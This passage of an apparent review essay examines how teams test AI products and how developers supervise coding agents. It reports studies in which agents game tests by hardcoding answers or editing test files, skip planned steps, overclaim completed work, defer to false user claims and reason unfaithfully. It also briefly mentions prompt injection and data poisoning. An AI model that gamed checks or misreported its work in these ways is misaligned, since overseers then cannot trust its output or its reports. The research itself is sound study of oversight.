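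Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, looked more closely at how people test such products. They interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 and identified ten testing practices. Not all the products were agents; they included chatbots, voice assistants and document summarisers. But most ran on general-purpose models that the teams had not trained.

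| Practice | Participants, of 19 |
|---|---|
| Trying out the product informally, or "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Consulting experts in the subject throughout development | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning vague goals such as "useful" into specific criteria | 14 |
| Choosing measures that the team can act on and explain | 14 |
| Turning one-off checks into reusable tools | 11 |
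| Agreeing with colleagues on what to test | 13 |
| Recording methods for later projects | 6 |
| Persuading the organisation to support evaluation | 10 |

A vibe check can be quite methodical, even though it relies on impressions. One designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, read the dialogue aloud, and scored each prompt in a large spreadsheet based on whether the lines sounded like the character.

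Standard benchmarks helped some teams choose a model, but one participant called them "bordering on useless" for the finished product. People at the same test could also disagree about whether it had gone well. A participant who worked on voice interfaces for cars described sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request, and the user was delighted by what the engineers considered a bug.

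Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement is a necessary response to unpredictable models and that researchers should support it rather than try to replace it. This is convincing for fictional dialogue, which has no correct answer to compare with, but less so for the clinical transcription product in the same study, because a reviewer can check the text against a recording of the consultation. Errors there also matter more, since the product's developer said that one wrong word can negate an entire report.

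### Prompt, retrieval or model?

A team that finds a failure still has to find its cause. Of the 19 participants, 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem the study calls the results-actionability gap.

Some results are too general for a team to know what to fix. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted this, but could not tell from her complaint whether to change the bot's persona, the length of its answers or something else. Similarly, one participant said that a team with a score of 4.6 out of ten would struggle to improve it without knowing the cause.

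The parts of the product also affect one another, so a repair to one can seem useless until another is repaired too. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers that they have 30 days to get a refund, when the limit is now 14. Retrieval, the search that finds documents for the model, returns only the old policy. Under its prompt (its written instructions), the model relies on the first document it receives. If an engineer repairs only the search, so that it returns both policies, the old one still comes first and the answer stays wrong. If the engineer instead changes only the prompt, so that the model prefers the newest document, the answer is still wrong because the search finds only the old policy.

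Six adjustable parts with two settings each make 64 combinations to try, and the same combination can give different answers to the same question. One participant described a model that worked "two times in five". If an engineer tries a new prompt five times and it works three times, that is very little evidence of an improvement. A team would need about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

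The researchers recommend changing one thing at a time, recording the effect, and planning in advance how to detect and fix each likely failure. This is sensible and takes less work than starting again, although one participant said starting again was sometimes easier. But an engineer who changed one thing at a time would miss the chatbot's double fault if they undid each repair that appeared to do nothing. Saving the documents that the search returned for each question would help the engineer find the double fault sooner.

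Teams may also lack a plan for bad results. One participant asked what would happen if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of whether its answers are supported by the retrieved documents. The best reply was "we'll monitor for trends". Nobody answered when the participant asked whether they would withdraw the product. Such a team could be excellent at detecting problems and still correct almost none of them.

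### When the supplier upgrades the model

A product that works well can fail after its supplier releases a better model. Engineers adjust the prompts, the surrounding code and the tests to one model's behavior. For instance, if the old model tended to leave out details, they may have told it several times to be thorough. A new model that follows instructions more closely could then respond with three pages where the next program expects one line.

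Pan and colleagues report that new models broke agents' workflows in this way, and that some teams kept old models running alongside new ones. One such agent, C10, assists with software development from start to finish. Upgrades also help explain why 14 of the 20 teams used models without training them further. Engineers said this training takes a lot of effort and that they may have to repeat it when the model changes.

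A new model can score higher on average and still fail at tasks the old one handled. Suppose the old model handles 920 of 1,000 routine tasks correctly and its replacement handles 950. The replacement could have fixed 60 of the old failures and introduced 30 others. Staff may have stopped checking those 30 tasks because they used to go well. Safety drivers had a similar problem when a software update changed how a familiar car behaved.

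An engineering team can reduce the risk by running the new model on saved tasks and examining every case where its results differ from the old model's. This requires a collection of past tasks with known good answers, which most of the 20 teams did not have.

### Were the limits a sign of weak models?

Pan and colleagues think human involvement may remain a deliberate design principle. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, read the same ten-step figure as a sign of "genuine capability limitations". They gave leading models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. In December 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them.

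Arithmetic supports their reading. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes ten steps about 60% of the time. At 99.5%, it can take about 100 steps with the same chance of success. A modest improvement in the model could therefore justify a much looser limit. The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, as the stronger models in the shop sometimes did.

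The experiment is less direct evidence. It did not vary the number of steps, so it cannot show that long runs caused the failures. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the simulated shop and benefits if models appear to need more training in such environments.

If weak models fully explained the limits, people should have relaxed them as models improved. Users of general-purpose agents did. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before returning control to the user. The median stayed around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, reports that Anthropic's staff stepped in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate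 on their hardest tasks doubled.

People went on to delegate longer tasks in 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of OpenAI's agent Codex and found that the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between January and June. *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) put that share at 25.6% of a sample of users. The task lengths are a model's estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran.

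The best figures on how long agents run come from OpenAI's own staff. According to Buteau's summary, *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. The 99th percentile was 71 hours in a single day, which is possible only with several agents working at once. OpenAI's employees know the product unusually well and have no limits on use, so these figures show what is possible rather than typical.

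Evidence from the second half of 2026 is more about who makes the decisions than how long agents run. Lorica's November review, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (2026), found that agents generally still worked within firm boundaries. At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate grid-planning simulations, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. Credit memos at DBS Bank are partly the work of specialised agents, linked in chains of 70 to 80, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica cautions that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

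The DBS example shows that how long agents run is separate from whether a person makes the final decision, though the ten-step figure combines the two. If each agent in the chain performs even one step, the system takes at least 70 steps before the final analysis, far beyond the limit most teams reported in 2025, yet a person still makes the final decision on the credit memo. Better models probably do allow longer runs, as Ritchie and colleagues' reading implies, but they do not remove the bank's reasons for making a person answerable for a loan.

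Surveys of companies give a rougher picture. A 2026 survey by the software firm Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), found that people verified 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that in August 56% of organisations with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may reflect a different mix of respondents more than a change of policy, and the figure combines current practice with plans.

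Longer runs also make it impractical to approve every action, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. It proposes that people make decisions at set points, based on each action's risk and reversibility, and that agents earn more freedom by proving reliable. Some companies lack even a basic way to stop an agent. In August, Plumb (2026) reported in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that 21% of enterprises could not halt runaway spending as it happened. A step limit would at least cap the amount spent.

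### What a test of the model alone misses

In the simulated shop, Ritchie and colleagues gave every model the same tools and unlimited use of them. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched another way.

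The experiment correctly counts this as a difference between models. But an engineer could also have made the search ignore spaces, and the weaker models would then have found the cards. A deployer who saw only the scores might pay for a stronger model when a small fix to the search would be enough.

The 40% failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm the failures would cause. A wrong answer from a read-only agent may waste a colleague's afternoon, while the same misunderstanding in an agent that can issue refunds costs money at once. A good score can understate the risk if the installed agent has carelessly set permissions or searches outdated documents. In these ways, the assumption that evaluators test the same system people use can fail.

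Developers still have good reasons to test the model without the controls. They cannot foresee every product that customers will build, and a customer can remove a restriction later. Tests of the finished product could also miss a rare but dangerous behaviour, just as a bank's own tests of a rented model could.

A deployer can learn from both kinds of test by recording what the agent attempts as well as what it achieves. Suppose an agent tries to make a forbidden change in 20 of 1,000 runs and its access rights block every attempt. A test of the whole system that counts only completed actions would show no violations, while a test without the access rights would show 20. The team needs the first result to decide whether the agent is safe to use today and the second to know what will happen if somebody widens its permissions.

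## Software developers supervising coding agents

Developers who use a coding agent for their own work have to judge each change as it arrives, unlike a team testing a product before release. The agent can read a codebase, edit files and run programs, and within minutes it may return hundreds of lines of code the developer has never seen.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Most participants used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms hesitant to take part. The researchers wanted heavy users at well-funded firms, and expected less experienced people to find supervision harder.

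### Four kinds of oversight

| Kind of oversight | What developers do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Block deletions, rule out certain code libraries, write standing instructions | They know little about how the agent works |
| Planning together | Agree on a design, split up the task, write a key piece of code themselves | They cannot tell how much detail the agent needs |
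| Watching during the run | Read the log of actions or the agent's reasoning, stop the run | An agent that has gone wrong is hard to redirect |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changes, run tests, ask for corrections | There is a lot of code, and they did not write it |

The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the four kinds partly reflect the questions, as they acknowledge.

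Developers put very different amounts of work into setting limits. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, another used the default settings, and a third used an agent that a different team had configured. A limit that software enforces is much stronger than a written instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions in public code repositories with the changes agents then made, and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never, so a developer could probably identify the ignored ones by checking a few changes.

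Developers planned with agents to save work later. One developer had learned not to let an agent work unsupervised on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Developers therefore split projects into small pieces that they could test separately.

The developers seldom watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small. On production software, a run typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so spotting a mistake halfway through would save very little time. Some prototypes took 20 minutes or more, but developers cared less about mistakes in those. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and it may not hold for the much longer runs that became common in 2026.

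Other developers also dislike constant supervision. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred to check in at milestones, and two preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, which 13 of the 21 shared, was subtle bugs that pass review.

Participants discussed reviewing an agent's work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. One participant read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that others took.

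### Trusting the plan

Several developers judged a finished change largely against the plan they had agreed on with the agent. One said, "I don't care what it does in between."

This works when there are few ways to get the plan wrong. For example, the plan might be to write one date-formatting function and use it on two export screens. An agent that can do the task will probably do it as planned, so the developer can learn nearly everything about the result from the plan.

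Supervision fails when the agent skips a step that nobody sees. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the plan was to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the bug and test the fix. The agent found the file, edited it and submitted the change without running either test, and the bug remained.

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs with four models and found that some models followed the plan closely while others often skipped or reordered steps. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate. The models were small or are now old, and the plan was the tool's standard one rather than one worked out with a developer, so the exact rates may not apply to the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. Agents also fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. When they followed the plan, they wrote a faulty test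 and then kept changing the code to pass it.

A developer can also read the reasoning that a model writes as it works, but this record is unreliable too. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. Models that used a hint mentioned it in well under 20% of cases. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason describe their reasoning more faithfully than other models do, but still far from perfectly.

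*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but that those decisions often did not follow from the reasoning before them. One of the interviewed developers checked that an agent's changes matched its stated reasons. If this finding holds for coding agents, this check will usually pass even when the decision was a bad one. The measured rate of mismatches varied about tenfold depending on how decisions were extracted from the text, so any single percentage deserves caution.

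### Treating passed tests as proof

Tests are quicker to read than code. One developer always had the agent run agreed tests and show the results, because a failure was easier to spot there than in the code changes. Another argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests covered everything the product's designers wanted.

This is close to true for a function that sorts customers by surname. A developer can write tests for an empty list, two identical names and names with accents, and know the right answer to each for certain. Some agents also run tests reliably. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran tests before their final message in all 288 steps that the researcher could check.

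*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible and hidden tests. In the database task, the visible tests checked selecting, joining and grouping rows separately, while the hidden tests combined these operations in one query. The written specification required both. Across the tasks, agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed many of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the average gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. The most blatant case was a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs and looked up the answers.

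The largest gaps also grew with program size, by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size was only a rough predictor. Developers are least able to read all the code in large programs, so they may rely more on tests for these programs, even though the tests are less reliable there.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The compiler clearly fits that description. A database whose parts do not work together may instead reflect a lack of skill, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they lacked skill. Either way, a developer who has shipped the database has the same problem. The distinction matters for alignment research because better models should make fewer mistakes from lack of skill but might become more ingenious at exploiting tests.

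*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides clearer evidence of deliberate-looking exploits. It put agents in a setting where they could easily hardcode answers or edit the test files. Codex and Claude Code both gamed the tests outright. An AI judge was highly effective at catching unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little.

Checking an agent's code by running tests is least reliable when the agent also wrote the tests, because it can build the same misunderstanding into both. In one run in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the agent reported that its one test had passed, but the code failed all three of the researcher's hidden tests.

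### Skimming

Developers coped with the volume of code by looking over function names, lists of changed files and the agent's summaries. One asked an agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change.

A developer can sometimes spot a discrepancy by glancing at the agent's summary and the list of changed files. If the summary describes a new sentence on a help page but the list includes the login system, the developer knows to ask why.

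*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a real case in which a user's program kept failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create them and stated that the tables would now be there when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The code that was supposed to create the tables discarded every command it received because each one began with a comment. Someone skimming the change would probably have missed the problem, since the agent had made a real edit in a sensible place and given a plausible explanation.

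Studies seem to conflict on how often agents' descriptions mislead. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) and found that only 1.7% had descriptions badly at odds with the code. By agent, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that descriptions generally matched the changes. But Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%.

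Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Gong and colleagues' automatic score compared features such as description length and the file types mentioned. It caught only about half of the bad descriptions in a hand-checked sample and could not detect whether a repair worked. Yang and colleagues checked claims against the record of the agent's work, and counted a report if even one sentence overclaimed. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task. Summaries therefore seem more reliable on what the agent changed than on whether the change works.

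Agents also overstate how thorough they have been. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files small enough to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of these incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that opened every file.

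Overclaiming is more common in some settings than in others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 set-ups on small repositories and found that most never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut. Long, repetitive reviews may give an agent more opportunity to stop early. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the records contradicted nine of the agents' reports, all of which had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure turned out to be wrong. These numbers are small, but they suggest that developers can ration their attention by checking claims of completion more carefully than admissions of partial completion or failure.

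### Deferring on unfamiliar matters

When developers did not know a library or a programming language, they tended to accept the agent's choices. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said.

Deferring to the agent can work if the developer can easily check the result another way. A developer who has never used a spreadsheet library can let the agent choose the function that reads the file, then compare the totals with those in the original spreadsheet.

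In Go, it is also easy to let several tasks write to the same ordinary map (a structure that stores data) at once, which can crash the program. A quick trial with one user would not reveal this, and every line would look normal to a newcomer. An experienced Go programmer would look for a lock that lets only one task write at a time.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. If each were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But an ambiguous prompt could easily mislead both, and if the second agent repeated half of the first one's mistakes, they would agree on a wrong answer 5% of the time.

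The agent may also defer to the developer. In *Low-Cost Assays*, users insisted on a claim that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the false claim in all six replies, while Claude Code and several other set-ups never did. Whether a developer's mistake about an unfamiliar codebase gets corrected may therefore depend on which agent they use.

### Why developers restart, and why they review again

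Developers who noticed that a run had gone wrong could pause it and explain the mistake, but some found this inefficient. "It doesn't get back on track," one said of an agent he had tried to redirect. He preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

One likely reason is that the model keeps working from everything in the session, including the mistake and the attempts to correct it. Another developer noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents began doing things he had not asked for. Liu and colleagues think a growing history makes the original plan less prominent, which would explain why repeating the plan helped. A restart clears the history, and a one-minute task takes little time to redo.

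Correcting the agent can take much longer. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with a misleading report, and the agent spent an average of nearly 13 minutes on it. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking. The user had challenged the agent in each of these cases, so they may have been harder than usual.

A developer who restarts the agent or asks it for a correction has to review the code again. A restart produces new code, and a correction may include unrequested changes to code the developer had already approved. If an agent's change is 300 lines long and needs three corrections, a careful developer reads 1,200 lines over four reviews. Software can highlight what changed since the last version, but an unchanged line can still behave differently if the code around it has changed.

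Reading code is also slow when someone else wrote it. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" trying to change a font size. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent.

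The assumption that checking work is easier than doing it holds only partly for code. Running a good test is far easier than writing the program, but understanding an unfamiliar program well enough to approve it may not be much easier than writing it.

### When someone must answer for the code

At a bank or an aircraft company, a developer may have to show an auditor who approved a change and on what evidence. This makes it harder to approve changes after only a glance, but reviewing every change equally closely would use up much of the time the agent saves.

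Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three levels of review, with examples from a fictional bank.

| Level | Example | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the threshold for approving a loan | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then approves the release |
| 2 | Changing the money-transfer screen in the bank's app | Approves the release |
| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem |

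A 2025 Bank of Thailand policy requires human involvement when a bank uses AI for functions such as credit approval. Kang proposes extending this idea to AI that writes the code behind those functions, with three levels of review, but no bank has supplied data on how the proposal works. Kang's central estimate, that banks would keep 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents, is calculated from assumed figures, including that only 10% of tasks need the strictest review. If 40% did, and the rest were split evenly between the other two levels, the estimate would fall to 77% with the other assumptions unchanged.

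The rule for sorting tasks also has a gap. Kang intends uncertain cases to go to level 1, but the published procedure sends every customer-facing change to level 2 unless the bank has listed it as strategic. It does this before it checks whether the case is uncertain or whether the code feeds into a function such as credit approval. A change to the form where customers enter their income could affect loan decisions and still skip the first approval.

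A type of task can move to a lighter level after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if it also meets other conditions such as approval by compliance staff. After 20 clean releases, the error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The approver at level 2 would also see much of the same material that developers skim, such as test results and a record of the agent's work. Kang recognises that reviewers may tire, and suggests tracking how long they spend on each review and how often they change anything.

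Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) provide a little evidence from actual engineers in *DUCTILE*. They built an agent for GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine components and employs Pradas-Gómez. The agent prepared data on the forces acting on an engine part. The new data differed from the previous batch in four ways, two of which could have caused errors without warning: the units were imperial instead of metric, and some forces needed a 4% correction.

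Two engineers did the same task with the agent. One approved a seven-step plan, let the agent work and then inspected its script and output. The other, who was new to agents, asked for one step at a time and checked each result. Both got the same correct answer. The agent also succeeded in ten further runs without changes to its set-up, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. According to the study's table, it would take 29 in a row to support 90% reliability.

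The rest of *DUCTILE* sets out requirements for such systems. The agent may choose the steps and write code, but verified engineering software must do the calculations. Engineers review the plan and sign off on the output, and the company repeats its tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the written procedures. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect people to contest the use of agents in certification. They also warn that removing routine tasks could leave engineers with exhausting supervisory work, which they say is already happening in software development.

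Reviewers can sign off on code without reading it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that the system can still be able to carry out a change after a reviewer has recorded a rejection. An approval step protects users only if a rejection stops the release.

### Necessary adaptation or empty safeguard?

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as "necessary adaptations". Agents produce too much, too quickly, for anyone to examine all of it, so developers settle for review that is good enough. Two of the researchers initially disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or were ways of coping. They resolved the disagreement by going back to the interviews to examine why developers used them.

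Developers can explain why they take a shortcut, but their reasons do not show that it catches errors, and the study did not record the errors they missed. The opposing view is that a shortcut can make the review useless as a safeguard. If the reviewer looks only at the agent's plan, its summary and the tests it wrote, the organisation has recorded an approval without independently checking the work. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that, in large programs, oversight is reduced to the test suite, which the agent then works to pass. Dhanorkar and colleagues themselves expect the shortcuts to conflict with legal requirements for human oversight.

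Programmers have given up line-by-line checking before. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* recounts how early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand until the FORTRAN language let them leave that job to a compiler, a program that translates readable code into those instructions. Checking every instruction became impractical, and over the following decades engineers developed other safeguards, including mathematical proofs, standard test suites and randomised tests. Programmers could stop reading the instructions because they had independent evidence about the compiler.

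By that standard, some of the four shortcuts are better than others. Tests that a person wrote or carefully reviewed are independent evidence, and a team can improve them. A plan or summary is mostly the agent's own account, so it can help a developer decide where to look but is a poor reason to skip the review. Deferring to the agent on unfamiliar matters adds no evidence unless the developer checks the result another way or asks someone who knows the subject.

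### Measuring review as developers do it

At work, developers decide whether to read a piece of code before they judge it. An experiment that hands people code and asks whether it is correct skips that decision, so it measures how often they detect faults in code they read, but not how often they read it. If reviewers detect 70% of the faults in code they read, but read only 30% of the changes that have passed their tests and use no other check, they will find 21% of the faults in those changes, and the experiment will have overstated their performance more than threefold.

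A better evaluation would give developers their usual tools and deadlines, provide the agent's plan, reasoning, summary and test results, and record what they open. It would include faults that developers are likely to miss when they take each shortcut, such as a skipped step in the plan, two features that work separately but not together, a fix that does nothing, and a mistake in a language the developer barely knows. It would also need many correct changes, to measure how often reviewers make good code worse and to keep them from reading more carefully than usual because they expect a fault in every change.

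As in a simulation of Allegheny's wrong scores, researchers could give two groups the same faulty code, with an accurate summary for one group and an overstated summary for the other, and compare how often each group approves it. They could vary the test results and plans in the same way.

The evaluation should continue after the first verdict. Developers should be able to ask for a correction or start again, and some corrections should introduce a new fault in code they have already approved. At the end, the researchers would count the faults that reach release, stopping them before they affect real users, and measure the total time spent on review.

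The comparison should also include automatic checkers. Yang and colleagues built one that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points better than asking the same model to look for false claims. A trial would have to test whether developers use the checker's warnings to decide what to read, or treat the absence of a warning as another reason not to read anything.

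## Which failures deployers and safety engineers plan for

When a coding agent wrongly reports that it has fixed a bug, the developer can repair the program without knowing why the report was wrong. An alignment researcher also wants to know whether the model misjudged its work or learned in training that confident reports win approval.

Deployers and safety engineers plan mainly for errors, leaks, attacks and misuse. Many alignment researchers focus instead on models that exploit flaws in their training or deceive the people who oversee them.

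### What developers worry about when they reuse a model

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studied people who build software on a model that somebody else trained. The researchers drew up a list of concerns from interviews with 16 developers, then asked 86 survey respondents to rate each one. They also sorted 874 reports from the public AI Incident Database by the same concerns, and a report could fall under several.

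| Concern | Interviewees, of 16 | Average rating, out of 5 | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable output | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Bad data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Bad data in the supplier's original training | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
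| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unsafe storage or transfer of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

Respondents rated everything as important, so the ratings hardly separate urgent concerns from minor ones. Irresponsible use, such as acting on output that nobody has checked, received the lowest rating but appeared in almost a third of the incidents. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers give it too little attention. They may be right, but the comparison gives more weight to failures that the public can see. A leak of private data may never become public, and if a developer removes the data before training, there is no incident to report. The two samples also differ, since safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars made up 20% of the incidents but only 9% of the projects that respondents described.

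Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested for failures, though some were far more thorough than others. One asked the model randomly chosen questions and read the answers. Another scored the outputs automatically and had people review those that scored low. A developer of speech recognition for rural children worked with local organisations to collect recordings of their accents, so that the product would not fail these children more often than other users. But only five interviewees described studying a model's published information for risks, and only three described working out who would use the software and what might harm them.

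Half the interviewees left some of the work to the companies that supplied their models, data or services. One said of choosing Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Some of this reliance makes sense, because only the supplier knows what went into the original training. But survey respondents rated suppliers' poor documentation as one of their two biggest difficulties, tied with a staff shortage, so they were depending on checks they could not see. Suppliers also cannot foresee every use. One interviewee worried about people using software for medical purposes without the necessary certification, and the software's developer is better placed than a supplier to prevent that.

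### Attacks on AI in 2020 and 2026

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers already relied on suppliers in this way. The researchers interviewed a developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations about attacks on their AI. In small firms, one person could hold both roles. A user of rented models expected the supplier to provide robust ones. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software from large companies had already survived serious attacks, which was often untrue.

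All 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed considered the security of their AI important, but only five had working knowledge of attacks specific to machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools. One analyst called such attacks "futuristic" compared with malware and fraudulent emails. Ten organisations said the attack that would hurt them most was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The researchers suspect they chose it because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting abuse within a day.

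Awareness of security threats seems to have grown slowly at first. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later studies. Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness among 72 practitioners, and Mink and colleagues found that a lack of exposure to attacks and tools kept awareness low.

By 2026, at least some practitioners were raising attacks on language models without being asked. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders, for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The researchers had prepared a list of five risks from using language models and deliberately left out attacks on the models themselves. But participants kept raising such attacks, including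 data poisoning and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

Trust in suppliers had also fallen, since 24 of the 25 interviewees did not trust the companies that provide language models to keep data safe. But the two groups differ too much to compare cleanly. Thurner and colleagues recruited security staff with experience of language models and asked mainly about using them for security work, while the 2020 interviews also included developers and asked about protecting an organisation's own models. One engineer in the later study still left problems to the supplier, saying "it's really not up to us" despite fearing that a biased model would overlook rare, sophisticated attacks.

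Participants worried most about over-reliance, because an analyst who believes a wrong answer can let an intruder through. One manager described how people skip a review because the model has worked well, then keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. Most participants wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. That is sensible for a single alert, but false alarms already exhaust analysts, and tired analysts are more likely to accept whatever the model says.

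### A returns agent, examined part by part

Safety engineers try to find failures before anyone has reported them. One of their oldest methods is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers used on the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The team lists what each part of a system has to do and how it could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the chance of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a priority number.

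In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle returned goods. The agent reads the customer's request, looks up the purchase, applies the refund policy and orders a refund. The payment system sends all refunds at midnight. At nine each morning a clerk receives a list of the previous day's refunds and can cancel any that look wrong.

| Task | Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
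|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Treats a complaint as a return | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Look up the order | Finds another customer's order | 6 | 2 | 4 | 48 |
| Apply the policy | Uses an outdated policy | 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 |
| Order the refund | Orders it twice | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The shop would deal with the outdated policy first. If a daily automatic check made that failure easy to detect, its detection score might fall from 6 to 2 and its priority from 120 to 40.

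A high detection score has to mean that the failure is hard to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, which would give the highest priority to the failures that are easiest to detect.

### The same agent as a system of controls

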